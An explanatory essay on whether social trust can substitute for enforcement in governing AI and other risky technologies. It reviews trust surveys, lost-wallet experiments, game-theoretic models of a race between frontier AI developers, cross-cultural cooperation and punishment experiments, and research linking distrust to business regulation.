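# Can social trust replace enforcement in governing AI and other risky technologies?

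## What social trust is and which coordination failures it could prevent

Social trust is people's willingness to rely on others in their society, including strangers. Economists and political scientists count it as part of social capital, the shared values and expectations that limit opportunism and let people cooperate without knowing each other. Earlier research has linked social capital to growth, innovation, crime and the quality of government, as Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues note in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (2025). Social trust varies widely between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 83 per cent of Swedes and 14 per cent of Turks said that most people can be trusted.

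Developers of a dangerous technology may all prefer that everyone be careful rather than race, but still race because none of them can count on the others to be careful. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all parties than another they could have reached by acting together. The usual remedy is enforcement, which means detecting violations of a rule and penalizing the violators. But enforcement is hard when the violation happens inside a company's own computers, or when the parties answer to different governments. If trust could prevent the same failures, a trusting society could manage with lighter rules, and a few companies might hold back based only on each other's word. Whether it can depends a good deal on the kind of trust.

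### Who trusts whom

Generalised trust is the belief that one can trust most people. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, add that it covers people one does not know personally and people socially unlike oneself. Particularised trust is limited to specific people or groups, because one knows them or because they are like oneself. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts, regulators or companies.

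Someone who trusts people in general must also trust some people in particular, but the reverse does not hold. The classic example is "Montegrano", the southern Italian town that Edward Banfield described in 1958, where people trusted their families and distrusted everyone else by default. Using surveys from 2005–07, Newton and Zmerli concluded that particularised trust looks necessary but not sufficient for generalised trust, and that both seem necessary but not sufficient for trust in political institutions. A country can therefore have plenty of generalised trust but little institutional trust. In the United States, for example, 55 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center in 2025 that most people can be trusted, while only 17 per cent trusted the federal government, according to the polling averages in the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*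 (2026).

This matters for technology because the parties to a race are seldom strangers. The heads of a few rival companies know one another by name and by record, so any trust between them is particularised. The trust that a regulator or the public has in the companies is institutional. Generalised trust, the kind researchers have measured in dozens of countries, describes neither relationship directly. Even if Swedes trust strangers, it takes separate evidence to show that Swedish firms will keep a promise to their competitors.

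Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a party in fact keeps its word. Trust is a belief about that and can be wrong in either direction. A company that would have kept its promise gains nothing from this if its rivals expect a breach and race ahead, and a company that everyone wrongly trusts profits from their restraint. (Confidence that rests on knowing the other side would suffer for a breach is something else again; social psychologists call it assurance, and the distinction returns with Japan's AI law.)

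### The survey question

Most of the comparative evidence comes from one survey question. The World Values Survey, which has run national surveys since 1981, asks people whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A country's score is the share of respondents who choose the first answer. Pew Research Center asks more bluntly whether most people can or can't be trusted.

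| Country | Most people can be trusted, 2025 (%) | Previous reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 83 | 71 (2020) |
| Netherlands | 79 | 74 (2020) |
| Canada | 73 | 71 (2020) |
| Germany | 72 | 59 (2020) |
| Japan | 65 | 64 (2020) |
| United Kingdom | 64 | 67 (2020) |
| South Korea | 62 | 57 (2020) |
| United States | 55 | 53 (2020) |
| France | 44 | 50 (2020) |
| India | 38 | 31 (2024) |
| Kenya | 20 | 24 (2024) |
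| Mexico | 18 | 17 (2024) |
| Turkey | 14 | 14 (2024) |

People tend to trust others more in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports a median of 59 per cent across the 16 high-income countries in the survey and 27 per cent across the nine middle-income ones. Trust has risen surprisingly fast in some countries, from 41 to 53 per cent in Indonesia in a single year and by 13 points in Germany in five years. These changes fit poorly with the idea that trust is a cultural inheritance that changes slowly. However, the 2020 readings date from the first months of the pandemic, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the World Values Survey items they used were quite stable from wave to wave.

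Trust scores from different surveys are not directly comparable. Newton and Zmerli report that in the World Values Survey of 2000, more than half the population chose the trusting answer in only eight of 93 nations, five of them in north-western Europe. Pew found such majorities in 11 of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025. The countries and years differ, but the wording probably matters too, since someone can think well of people and still agree that it is wise to be careful. Results also vary within one country and one pollster. Pew's 25-country survey put American trust at 55 per cent, but a second Pew study that year put it at 34 per cent, according to *Why Trust Matters for Employers*, a summary for managers.

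People who give a distrustful answer in a survey do not necessarily have a low opinion of their neighbours. In Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform*, 20 per cent of Kenyans said that most people can be trusted, yet 72 per cent rated the morals of their compatriots as good. The figures were 38 and 88 per cent in India, and 14 and 51 per cent in Turkey. A Kenyan may believe that most people are decent and still think it rash to rely on someone without knowing more about them. Such caution may have as much to do with the harm a mistake could cause as with other people's character.

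The main doubt about the standard question is whether "most people" means the same thing in different countries. If a respondent in one country pictures all of humanity and a respondent in another pictures colleagues and neighbours, their answers are not comparable. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, estimated how wide a circle respondents have in mind, which they call the radius of trust. The World Values Survey had just added separate questions about trust in in-groups and in out-groups, and they looked at which of these went along with a trusting answer to the standard question in each of 51 countries. Where the answer tracks trust in out-groups, "most people" means strangers. This was predominantly so in 41 countries. But the radius was substantially narrower in Confucian countries and wider in wealthy ones, and correcting for it moved some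 countries dramatically in the ranking. van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, found a similar pattern in data from 36 countries, with a wider radius in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones.

This matters most for China. It scores high on the standard question, close to the Nordic countries, but if its radius of trust is narrow, part of that score reflects trust in people the respondents are already close to. The radius estimates use data from the mid-2000s, and China has changed a great deal since. Pew did not survey China in 2025. The measure is therefore weakest for one of the two countries with the leading AI developers.

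### Lost wallets as a check on the surveys

People give up nothing by answering a survey, so checking whether their answers match their behaviour requires a situation in which honesty towards a stranger takes some sacrifice. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) created one in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet round the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and left without giving a name. The wallets were transparent card cases holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with an invented owner's email address. Some contained no money and others the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

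Countries' average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent and line up fairly well with the surveys. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the wallet data with eight survey measures and found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher on the standard trust question had reporting rates 9.5 percentage points higher. In the 30 countries where they could correct for measurement error, the correlation was 0.58 before the correction and 0.69 after it. This leaves half or more of the variation between countries unexplained, but it is a respectable result for a single question. The Global Preferences Survey's trust question, which asks people how far they assume that others "have only the best intentions", did much worse, and its country averages hardly predicted reporting rates. The standard question therefore seems to capture something about how people behave that a similar-sounding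 question may miss.

China is again the difficult case. It came last, with 7 per cent of the moneyless wallets reported. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) say an obvious reason is that ordinary people in China seldom use email. When they put a code for the messaging app WeChat on the wallets instead, 59.3 per cent of recipients in Shanghai and Beijing made contact, though they warn that the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment in ten Chinese cities and then went back to ask for the wallets. Yan (2023) reports in *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, that only 27.4 per cent of the recipients had emailed, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets.

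Yang's team explained the gap by collectivism, arguing that people in collectivist cultures keep a lost object safe and wait for its owner. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, who worked on the original study, disputed this in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”* and traced the statistical link to a mistake. The regression already contained a separate term for every city, and the collectivism score did not vary within a city, so its coefficient swung from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on which city served as the baseline. They also noted that 88 per cent of the wallets came back complete when the recipient had emailed, against 64 per cent when the recipient had not. The correction looks right, and it disposes of the cultural explanation as tested. It does not restore the original ranking, because nobody tried to collect the wallets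 whose recipients had not emailed in the other 39 countries. China's high score on the survey question may therefore be too high, and its low score in the experiment is probably too low, so neither gives much support to an argument about AI.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain why recipients were more likely to report wallets that held more money. They reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets holding 94.15 dollars, the rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Bystanders, security cameras and differences between American states in lost-property law did not meaningfully explain the rise. The researchers' explanation is that people care about the owner and dislike seeing themselves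 as thieves, and that keeping more money feels more like theft.

Only 18 per cent of the public sample and 29 per cent of the economists correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the money. In a survey that offered a prize for accuracy, 299 members of the public predicted American reporting rates of 73 per cent for the empty wallet, 65 for the small sum and 55 for the large one. A sample of 279 leading academic economists predicted 69, 69 and 66. On average, both groups expected people to respond to temptation less honestly than they did. It is doubtful how far this result carries over to companies, because a clerk deciding alone at a counter what to do with about 94 dollars, unlike a company, has no investors and no competitor who will take the money if the clerk does not.

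### Two kinds of failure

Having a competitor changes the problem, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Two frontier AI developers (companies that build the most capable AI models of their time) must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. The remaining payoff, for racing while the other holds back, determines what kind of game they are playing.

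| One developer's payoff | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 (assurance game) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone yields 3, because a lead is worth something but less than a world in which both developers are careful. Let p be a developer's trust in the other, meaning the probability it assigns to the other holding back. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Two developers who trust each other at 0.7 both hold back and get 4. Two with the same payoffs who trust each other at 0.6 both race and get 2, so the difference in outcome comes only from their beliefs about each other.

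If racing alone yields 5, a lead is worth more than joint restraint. Restraint still yields 4p, but racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. The advantage of racing is then 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot exceed 1, so no level of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint will race, because racing yields 5 and restraint yields 4.

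The difference matters for verification, which means checking whether a party has kept a commitment, with or without a penalty attached. In the assurance game, proof that a rival is holding back raises p and may be enough for the parties to cooperate, but in the prisoner's dilemma a developer with the same proof still does better by going ahead.

Enforcement can turn one game into the other. If racing carries an expected penalty of 1.5, such as a fine of 3 with an even chance of detection, racing alone pays 3.5 and mutual racing pays 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 3p on average and restraint 4p, so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/2. With an expected penalty of f, the trust required is 2 − f. A penalty of 1 or less does not make restraint the better choice, however much the developers trust each other. Between 1 and 2, restraint is better only if trust is high enough. At 2 or more,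 a developer does best to hold back even if it expects the other to race, so trust is no longer needed.

Shame can serve as the penalty instead of a fine. If breaking their word would feel as bad to a company's leaders as a loss of 1.5, their payoffs are the same as with a fine of that size. The clerks' dislike of feeling like thieves has the same effect. Trustworthiness can therefore change the payoffs, while trust can change only the odds of cooperation under the existing payoffs. Losing a rival's future cooperation can also serve as a penalty if the parties expect to deal with each other again.

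Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs depend partly on how much executives think a lead is worth and how likely they think disaster is. Two companies may disagree on both. If one thinks it is in an assurance game and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the second will race, and the first will race too once it understands this. Formal models of an AI race, which are better discussed with the slowdown proposals of 2026, explicitly include speed and the risk of disaster in the payoffs.

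### More than two parties

Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and the benefit of restraint is lost if even one of them races. The developer thinks each rival has a 0.9 chance of holding back, which is a high level of trust between competitors. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. This is below the 2/3 that the assurance game requires, so the developer races despite its trust in each rival. It would need to trust each of them at about 0.92 to reach the threshold. In the other game, with the penalty of 1.5, the threshold is 1/2, so 0.59 is enough. With ten rivals, the chance falls to about 0.35, which is below the threshold in both games.

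Independence is a strong assumption, because companies under the same law and public pressure may tend to keep or break their word together. If they do, the chance that all hold back is above 0.59, though never above 0.9. A single company that races ahead may also do only partial damage to the rest. Still, trust that is ample between two parties can be too little among six, and a country's trust score is not adjusted for the number of firms in an industry.

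### Substitutes or complements

Trust and enforcement are substitutes if more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if each makes the other work better. The example shows both. When the penalty is between 1 and 2, each increase of 0.1 reduces the trust required by 0.1, so the two are substitutes. When the penalty is below 1, trust has no effect until the penalty rises, so they are complements. There may therefore be no general answer to whether trust can replace enforcement, because it depends on how tempting the breach is and how much enforcement already exists.

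There are also reasons beyond the arithmetic to expect trust and enforcement to complement each other. Gächter and Schulz (2016) suggest that good institutions and people's intrinsic honesty may go together, because even very strong institutions cannot control every part of life, and because people tend to follow what they see most others do. Where cheating goes unpunished and becomes common, honest people have less reason to stay honest. Trust may also help to build enforcement. In the 25 countries it surveyed, Pew Research Center found that people who say most people can be trusted are more likely to support cooperative foreign policies. If that support extends to treaties with inspectors and penalties, public trust would help enforcement more than replace it.

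To tell whether trust made enforcement less necessary or made it work in a real case, we need to know who trusted whom, what the parties could observe about each other, and what penalty they faced for breaking the rule. The penalty is easy to miss because it may not be written into the rule. Customers may leave, an insurer may refuse cover, or the government may be known to have a stricter law ready. A high-trust country that keeps a rule with no fine attached can therefore be mistaken for a case where trust replaced enforcement.

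## Cooperation experiments in high-trust and low-trust societies

If trust and enforcement are substitutes, penalties should increase cooperation most where people distrust each other, because people who trust each other would largely cooperate anyway. If trust and enforcement are complements, penalties should increase cooperation most where trust is high. Experimental economists can test this with two versions of a game that differ only in whether they allow penalties.

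### The public goods game

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had groups of four students play a public goods game for real money. Each player starts a round with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project, keeping the rest. For every token in the project, each of the four players earns 0.4 tokens, including those who put in nothing.

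Each player ends the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if all four keep everything. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the other three get 24 each. Each token a player contributes reduces that player's own payoff by 0.6 tokens, whatever the others do. The game is therefore a four-player prisoner's dilemma, and a player who cares only about money has no reason to contribute, however much they trust the others.

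In the version with penalties, players see what each of the others contributed and can then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and the target three. In the example above, free riding pays 12 tokens more than contributing, so it becomes a loss if the other three players assign five points in total, which cost the free rider 15 tokens. The punishers spend five tokens between them, and a selfish player would leave the punishing to someone else, so the rules don't guarantee that anyone will enforce cooperation.

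### Punishment of generous players

Herrmann and his colleagues ran both versions with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each version lasted ten rounds, the groups stayed the same throughout, and nobody learned who had punished them. Without punishment, contributions fell over the rounds almost everywhere. With punishment, they held steady or rose, but their level varied widely from city to city.

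| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
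| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Penalties almost doubled the gap in contributions between the most and the least cooperative city, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. In five of the 16 cities, penalties made no statistically significant difference. Unwillingness to cooperate does not explain this, since students in Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk contributed more than students in Boston and Zurich when nobody could punish.

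Cooperation suffered in some cities because players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and his colleagues call this antisocial punishment. Free riders were punished to a fairly similar degree everywhere, but the punishment of generous players varied enormously. It was lowest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and highest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and in some cities generous players were punished as much as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (the rank correlation is −0.90). Antisocial punishment also made punishing free riders less effective, perhaps because a free rider who expects to lose tokens either way has little reason to contribute more.

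Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing generous players. Free riders who have just lost tokens cannot see who took them, but they can guess that it was a high contributor and retaliate in the next round. Players punished generous group members more after being punished themselves in the previous round, although the effect was statistically clear in only about half of the cities. Some may also have disliked looking bad next to more generous players, or wanted to finish ahead of the others.

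Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those with weak civic norms, where survey respondents were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal sanctions and formal law enforcement are complements, because people punish each other more usefully in countries where the courts and police also work. This contradicts many earlier works on social capital, which held that informal sanctions fill the gap where formal ones fail. However, civic norms and the rule of law are distinct from generalised trust, which another study examined.

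### Trust and the effect of punishment

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) pooled 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. Each study compared a public goods game with peer punishment to one without it. Across all societies, punishment raised average cooperation by 0.77 standard deviations (the effect size d). The sample seemed to lack small studies with weak effects, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.57.

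Punishment increased cooperation more in high-trust societies. The effect size was 1.12 in Denmark, 1.04 in Switzerland and 1.76 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.33 in Turkey, 0.22 in South Africa and −0.16 in Greece. A society's score on the standard trust question accounted for 11 per cent of the variation between results, with a standardised coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient stayed between 0.23 and 0.38 when Balliet and Van Lange controlled for experimental design and various combinations of national wealth, inequality, democracy, market competition, religious attendance and civic norms.

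Researchers have suggested that punishment increases cooperation more in trusting societies because people there see someone who pays to punish a free rider as acting for the group, so the free rider feels guilty and contributes more. Where trust is low, the same punishment may look like an attack and make its target angry. Enforcement could also build trust, since people who see others enforce the rules have more reason to trust strangers.

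The result suggests that trust and enforcement are complements, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 83 studies in 18 societies implies. Twelve of the societies contribute a single result each, and ten of those twelve results come from the experiment in the table above. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't independently confirm the findings of Herrmann and his colleagues, and its own findings for low-trust societies rest heavily on the same students in Athens, Istanbul and Minsk. The regressions also treat 69 results as separate observations, although trust takes only 18 different values, which overstates the statistical significance.

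Some of the country averages mislead as well. Russia's effect of 0.03 looks like a complete failure of punishment, but six of its seven results come from games that lasted only one round, so that a punished player had no later round in which to improve. In the ten-round game in Samara the effect was 0.39. (The comparison still favours the trusting society, because one-round games in Switzerland gave about 0.3.)

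Saudi Arabia fits the trust explanation less well. According to the trust scores in the meta-analysis, about 53 per cent of young Saudis think that most people can be trusted, compared with about 30 per cent of young Americans. Yet punishment had no effect on cooperation in Riyadh, while its effect in the United States was 0.81. Trust is evidently not enough to make punishment work, and punishment can work where trust is only moderate. Turkey is a similar exception to the civic norms explanation, since it has the highest civic norms score in the meta-analysis but one of the weaker punishment effects.

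### Cooperation without penalties

If trust can replace enforcement, people in trusting societies should cooperate more when nobody can punish them. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, looked for this pattern in 1,506 studies from 70 societies and did not find it. After they controlled for ten features of the experiments, societies differed very little in how much their members cooperated with strangers. None of the explanations the researchers had registered in advance, including trust, accounted for the small differences that remained.

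This does not contradict Balliet and Van Lange, who measured how much punishment increases cooperation, not how much people cooperate overall. If both findings are right, high trust does little to increase cooperation by itself but makes penalties work better, which is the opposite of what replacing enforcement would require.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a two-person prisoner's dilemma online. The rules were the same in every country, so the results don't need adjusting for differences in design. Each player had ten units and could give any number to a partner, who received double. The average share given ranged from 34 per cent in Japan to 49 per cent in Bolivia. Cooperation was higher in individualist and egalitarian countries and in those where people form new relationships easily,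 but the ranking by cooperation bore little resemblance to the ranking by trust. Turkish and Dutch players both gave 43 per cent, although the Dutch were more than five times as likely to express trust in the Pew Research Center's survey.

In almost every nation, players gave somewhat more to compatriots than to foreigners or to partners of unknown nationality. The size of the gap did not depend on the rule of law or the other national characteristics that Romano and his colleagues examined. They attributed it more to a preference for compatriots than to hostility towards outsiders. The gap was small, but any agreement between companies in different countries would have to overcome it.

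The largest experiment of this kind does find a link between trust and cooperation. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) put one question to 50,339 people in representative samples from 125 countries. In the American version, each respondent could choose 100 dollars or 70 dollars. If both the respondent and a stranger from the same country chose 70, the researchers would donate 400 dollars to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent chose the smaller sum, with national figures ranging from 28 per cent in Egypt to 92 per cent in the most cooperative country. In countries one standard deviation higher on trust, cooperation was about 0.43 standard deviations higher. Respondents' guesses about how many others would cooperate were a stronger predictor, with a corresponding figure of 0.57.

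Andre and colleagues explain their disagreement with Spadaro's team by the quality of the data. The older studies mostly used students and Western samples, and their rules varied so much that statistical adjustment may have failed to make them comparable. This is plausible, but the payoffs offer another explanation. A respondent who gives up 30 dollars achieves nothing unless the partner does the same. Someone to whom the donation is worth 50 dollars should therefore give up the money only if they think the partner is at least 60 per cent likely to do so too. For such people this is an assurance game, in which trust matters by construction. In the prisoner's dilemma that Romano's team used, a gift benefits the partner whatever the partner does, so trust has less work to do. (The choice of charity may also matter, since people who do not care about global warming have no reason to cooperate.)

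Experiments in four countries show more directly how expectations affect cooperation. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz, Gächter and colleagues (2023) asked students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey to decide how much to contribute in a one-round public goods game, to say how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, and to guess what that average would be. Their answers can separate people who would not cooperate even with cooperative partners from people who would, but expect others to contribute little.

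The American and British students contributed 7.1 and 7.9 of their 20 tokens, the Moroccans 4.6 and the Turks 5.7. In all four countries, the most common type was the conditional cooperator, who gives more when others give more. In a simulation, beliefs about how much others would contribute accounted for 37 per cent of the gap between the two pairs of countries, and differences in willingness to cooperate accounted for 14 per cent, leaving about half unexplained. Beliefs also explain Morocco's low contributions much better than Turkey's, because the Turkish students expected nearly as much from their partners as the American students did but contributed less.

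When Weber and his colleagues added a punishment stage, contributions rose from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens in the United States and from 7.9 to 10.4 in the United Kingdom, but did not change significantly in Morocco or Turkey. This result again fits the complementary pattern. Antisocial punishment cannot explain it this time, because the Moroccans and Turks punished generous players slightly less than the Americans and British did. The game had only one round, so players could not take revenge, which supports the view that revenge drove much of the antisocial punishment in the ten-round games. The Moroccan students also expected less punishment for free riding than students elsewhere did, so the threat of punishment would have deterred them less.

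### Control and goodwill

Two well-known experiments suggest that penalties can destroy people's existing goodwill, contrary to the assumption so far that they add to it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points and let that player pass any number to a partner, who received double. The partner could leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer. With low minimums, players on average passed on less than when the partner left the choice free. With the highest minimum, the guaranteed transfer made up for the lost goodwill.

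The other experiment, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), took place in ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

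Neither result shows that penalties generally backfire. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. They found the hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 2,340 cooperation rates from games between strangers, found higher cooperation where players could face sanctions. People may not resent sanctions much, either. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which players regarded an interaction as fairer under any form of punishment system than without one.

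The day-care result matters most for weak penalties. In the earlier example of two AI developers, a token fine that displaced the leaders' sense of shame could lead them to race, whereas a heavy fine would more than offset the lost shame. A regulator who relies on company leaders' conscience therefore has reason to avoid token fines but not heavy ones.

### Students and companies

The money in these experiments is trivial by a company's standards. Weber's American students earned 13.87 dollars on average, and a respondent in the 125-country study had roughly one chance in 1,140 of receiving anything. Within the range that researchers can afford, the stakes seem not to affect cooperation. Real payment made no significant difference in *Institutions and Cooperation*, or in the three countries where Romano and colleagues compared real with hypothetical sums. But no laboratory can offer a player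 anything like a lead in a major industry, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how a board would behave with billions at stake.

A more serious difference is that the experimenter shows every player exactly what the others contributed before anyone punishes, while rival developers are not shown what the others do. The experiments therefore test only players' willingness to impose a penalty and not their ability to detect violations. Their results for punishment probably overstate how well companies could enforce rules on each other.

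The risk of retaliation supports the same conclusion. According to *Punishment*, a review of laboratory and other evidence, most studies in which punishment raises cooperation prevent those punished from retaliating. But a company that publicly accuses a rival or cuts off the rival's supplies can expect retaliation.

Other differences suggest that companies might cooperate more than the players did. The students did not know each other, so their behaviour reflects trust in strangers, not the particularised trust that rival executives may have. Executives can also talk to each other, within the limits of competition law. In the meta-analysis, communication raised cooperation, and the effect was stronger where private and common interests conflicted more sharply.

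The payoff structure may matter more than any of this. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran the standard game in southern Europe and confirmed that antisocial punishment damages cooperation there. They then changed one rule, so that the lowest contribution determined what the whole group earned. Under this rule, punishment raised contributions substantially, and players used it less. A technology race in which one reckless company can undo everyone else's caution resembles the second game more than the first. If so, the failures in Athens and Riyadh may be a poor guide to such a race, even for companies in low-trust countries.

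Field evidence is scarce, but lending to small groups whose members are liable for each other's debts comes fairly close to a public goods game with real consequences. In *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026) compared several possible reasons why such groups repay. Measures of punishment had the strongest positive association with repayment, though results varied widely between studies. These borrowers often know each other, which suggests that particularised trust does not make penalties unnecessary either.

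In most of the experiments the players punish each other, whereas a regulator can punish from outside and need not fear revenge. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* grouped uncooperative players together and varied the strength of the institution that punished free riding. These groups cooperated very little under a weak institution and at very high levels under a strong one, so strong enforcement made up for a lack of goodwill. But when the players could vote on the penalties, the uncooperative groups tended not to choose heavier ones, although they stood to gain the most from them.

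## Why low-trust countries regulate business more

In laboratory games, penalties work better where people trust each other. But high-trust countries have fewer legal barriers to starting a business, so at the national level trust seems to substitute for rules. Economists disagree about why, and the policy lesson depends on which explanation is right.

The research grew out of two works of the 1990s. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared the regional governments that Italy set up in 1970. They had similar powers, but those in the north generally worked better, which Putnam attributed to stronger civic traditions there. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) compared countries and found that economies grew faster where trust was higher. According to *Trust, regulation, and market efficiency* (Cline, Williamson and Xiong, 2022), Knack and Keefer also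 showed that people in trusting societies depend less on formal institutions to enforce agreements. If so, such societies might also need fewer rules.

### Distrust and the steps to open a business

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compares distrust with business regulation across countries. It measures distrust as the share of people who gave the cautious answer to the World Values Survey's standard trust question between 1981 and 2003. Its main measure of regulation is the number of procedures an entrepreneur had to complete to open a business legally in 1999, as counted by Simeon Djankov and colleagues. Across 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the number of procedures (R² = 0.32). The Nordic and English-speaking countries require few procedures, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tend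 to require many.

The link holds after controlling for income, education and population. The coefficient on distrust is then 1.43, so a country with 10 percentage points more distrust has about 15 per cent more procedures, and one with 50 points more has about twice as many. Price controls and the formality of court proceedings follow the same pattern.

Employment law fits this pattern less well. Distrust accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation in how rigid it is, and Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid rules. Among poor countries alone, the correlation between trust and regulation disappears. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to the former socialist countries, which had little regulation and little trust because, they argue, they had not settled into a stable state. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact.

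### Why people want rules from corrupt officials

People in low-trust countries often distrust their governments as well, yet they want to give officials more power. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which people are either civic or uncivic. Only uncivic people do harm when they run a business, for instance by polluting. Everyone votes on whether to restrict entry into business. The officials who apply the restrictions come from the same population. Civic officials turn down every applicant because they cannot tell who is civic. Uncivic officials sell permits, and only uncivic applicants are willing to pay.

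A business in the model produces between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. Suppose that each uncivic business also does harm worth 2. If everyone is uncivic and there are no rules, everyone opens a business and society ends up with 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If there are rules, officials ask for a bribe of 0.5, the price that earns them the most, and only the more productive half of applicants can afford it. They produce 0.75 each on average, or 0.375 across the whole population, and do harm worth 1. The total is −0.625. (The bribes only move money from one person to another.)

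Corrupt regulation is therefore bad, but better than no regulation, because the bribe keeps out half the harmful businesses. People would prefer even tighter control, since banning private business completely would raise the total to 0.

| Share of civic people (%) | Society's total without rules | Society's total with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −0.16 |
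| 0 | −1.50 | −0.63 |

With these numbers, people vote for rules whenever fewer than about 73 per cent of them are civic.

In the model, families choose whether to raise their children to be civic, and the rules also affect that choice. In a regulated society, uncivic people can collect bribes as officials and buy permits as entrepreneurs. If everyone there is uncivic, each person is better off than a civic person would be, by 0.375 in the model's units. Without rules there are no bribes to collect, and civic people do slightly better. The model therefore has two stable outcomes. If people expect others to be civic, they raise civic children and vote against rules. If they expect others to be uncivic, they raise uncivic children and vote for rules, and the resulting regulation, corruption and distrust give them reasons to keep doing so.

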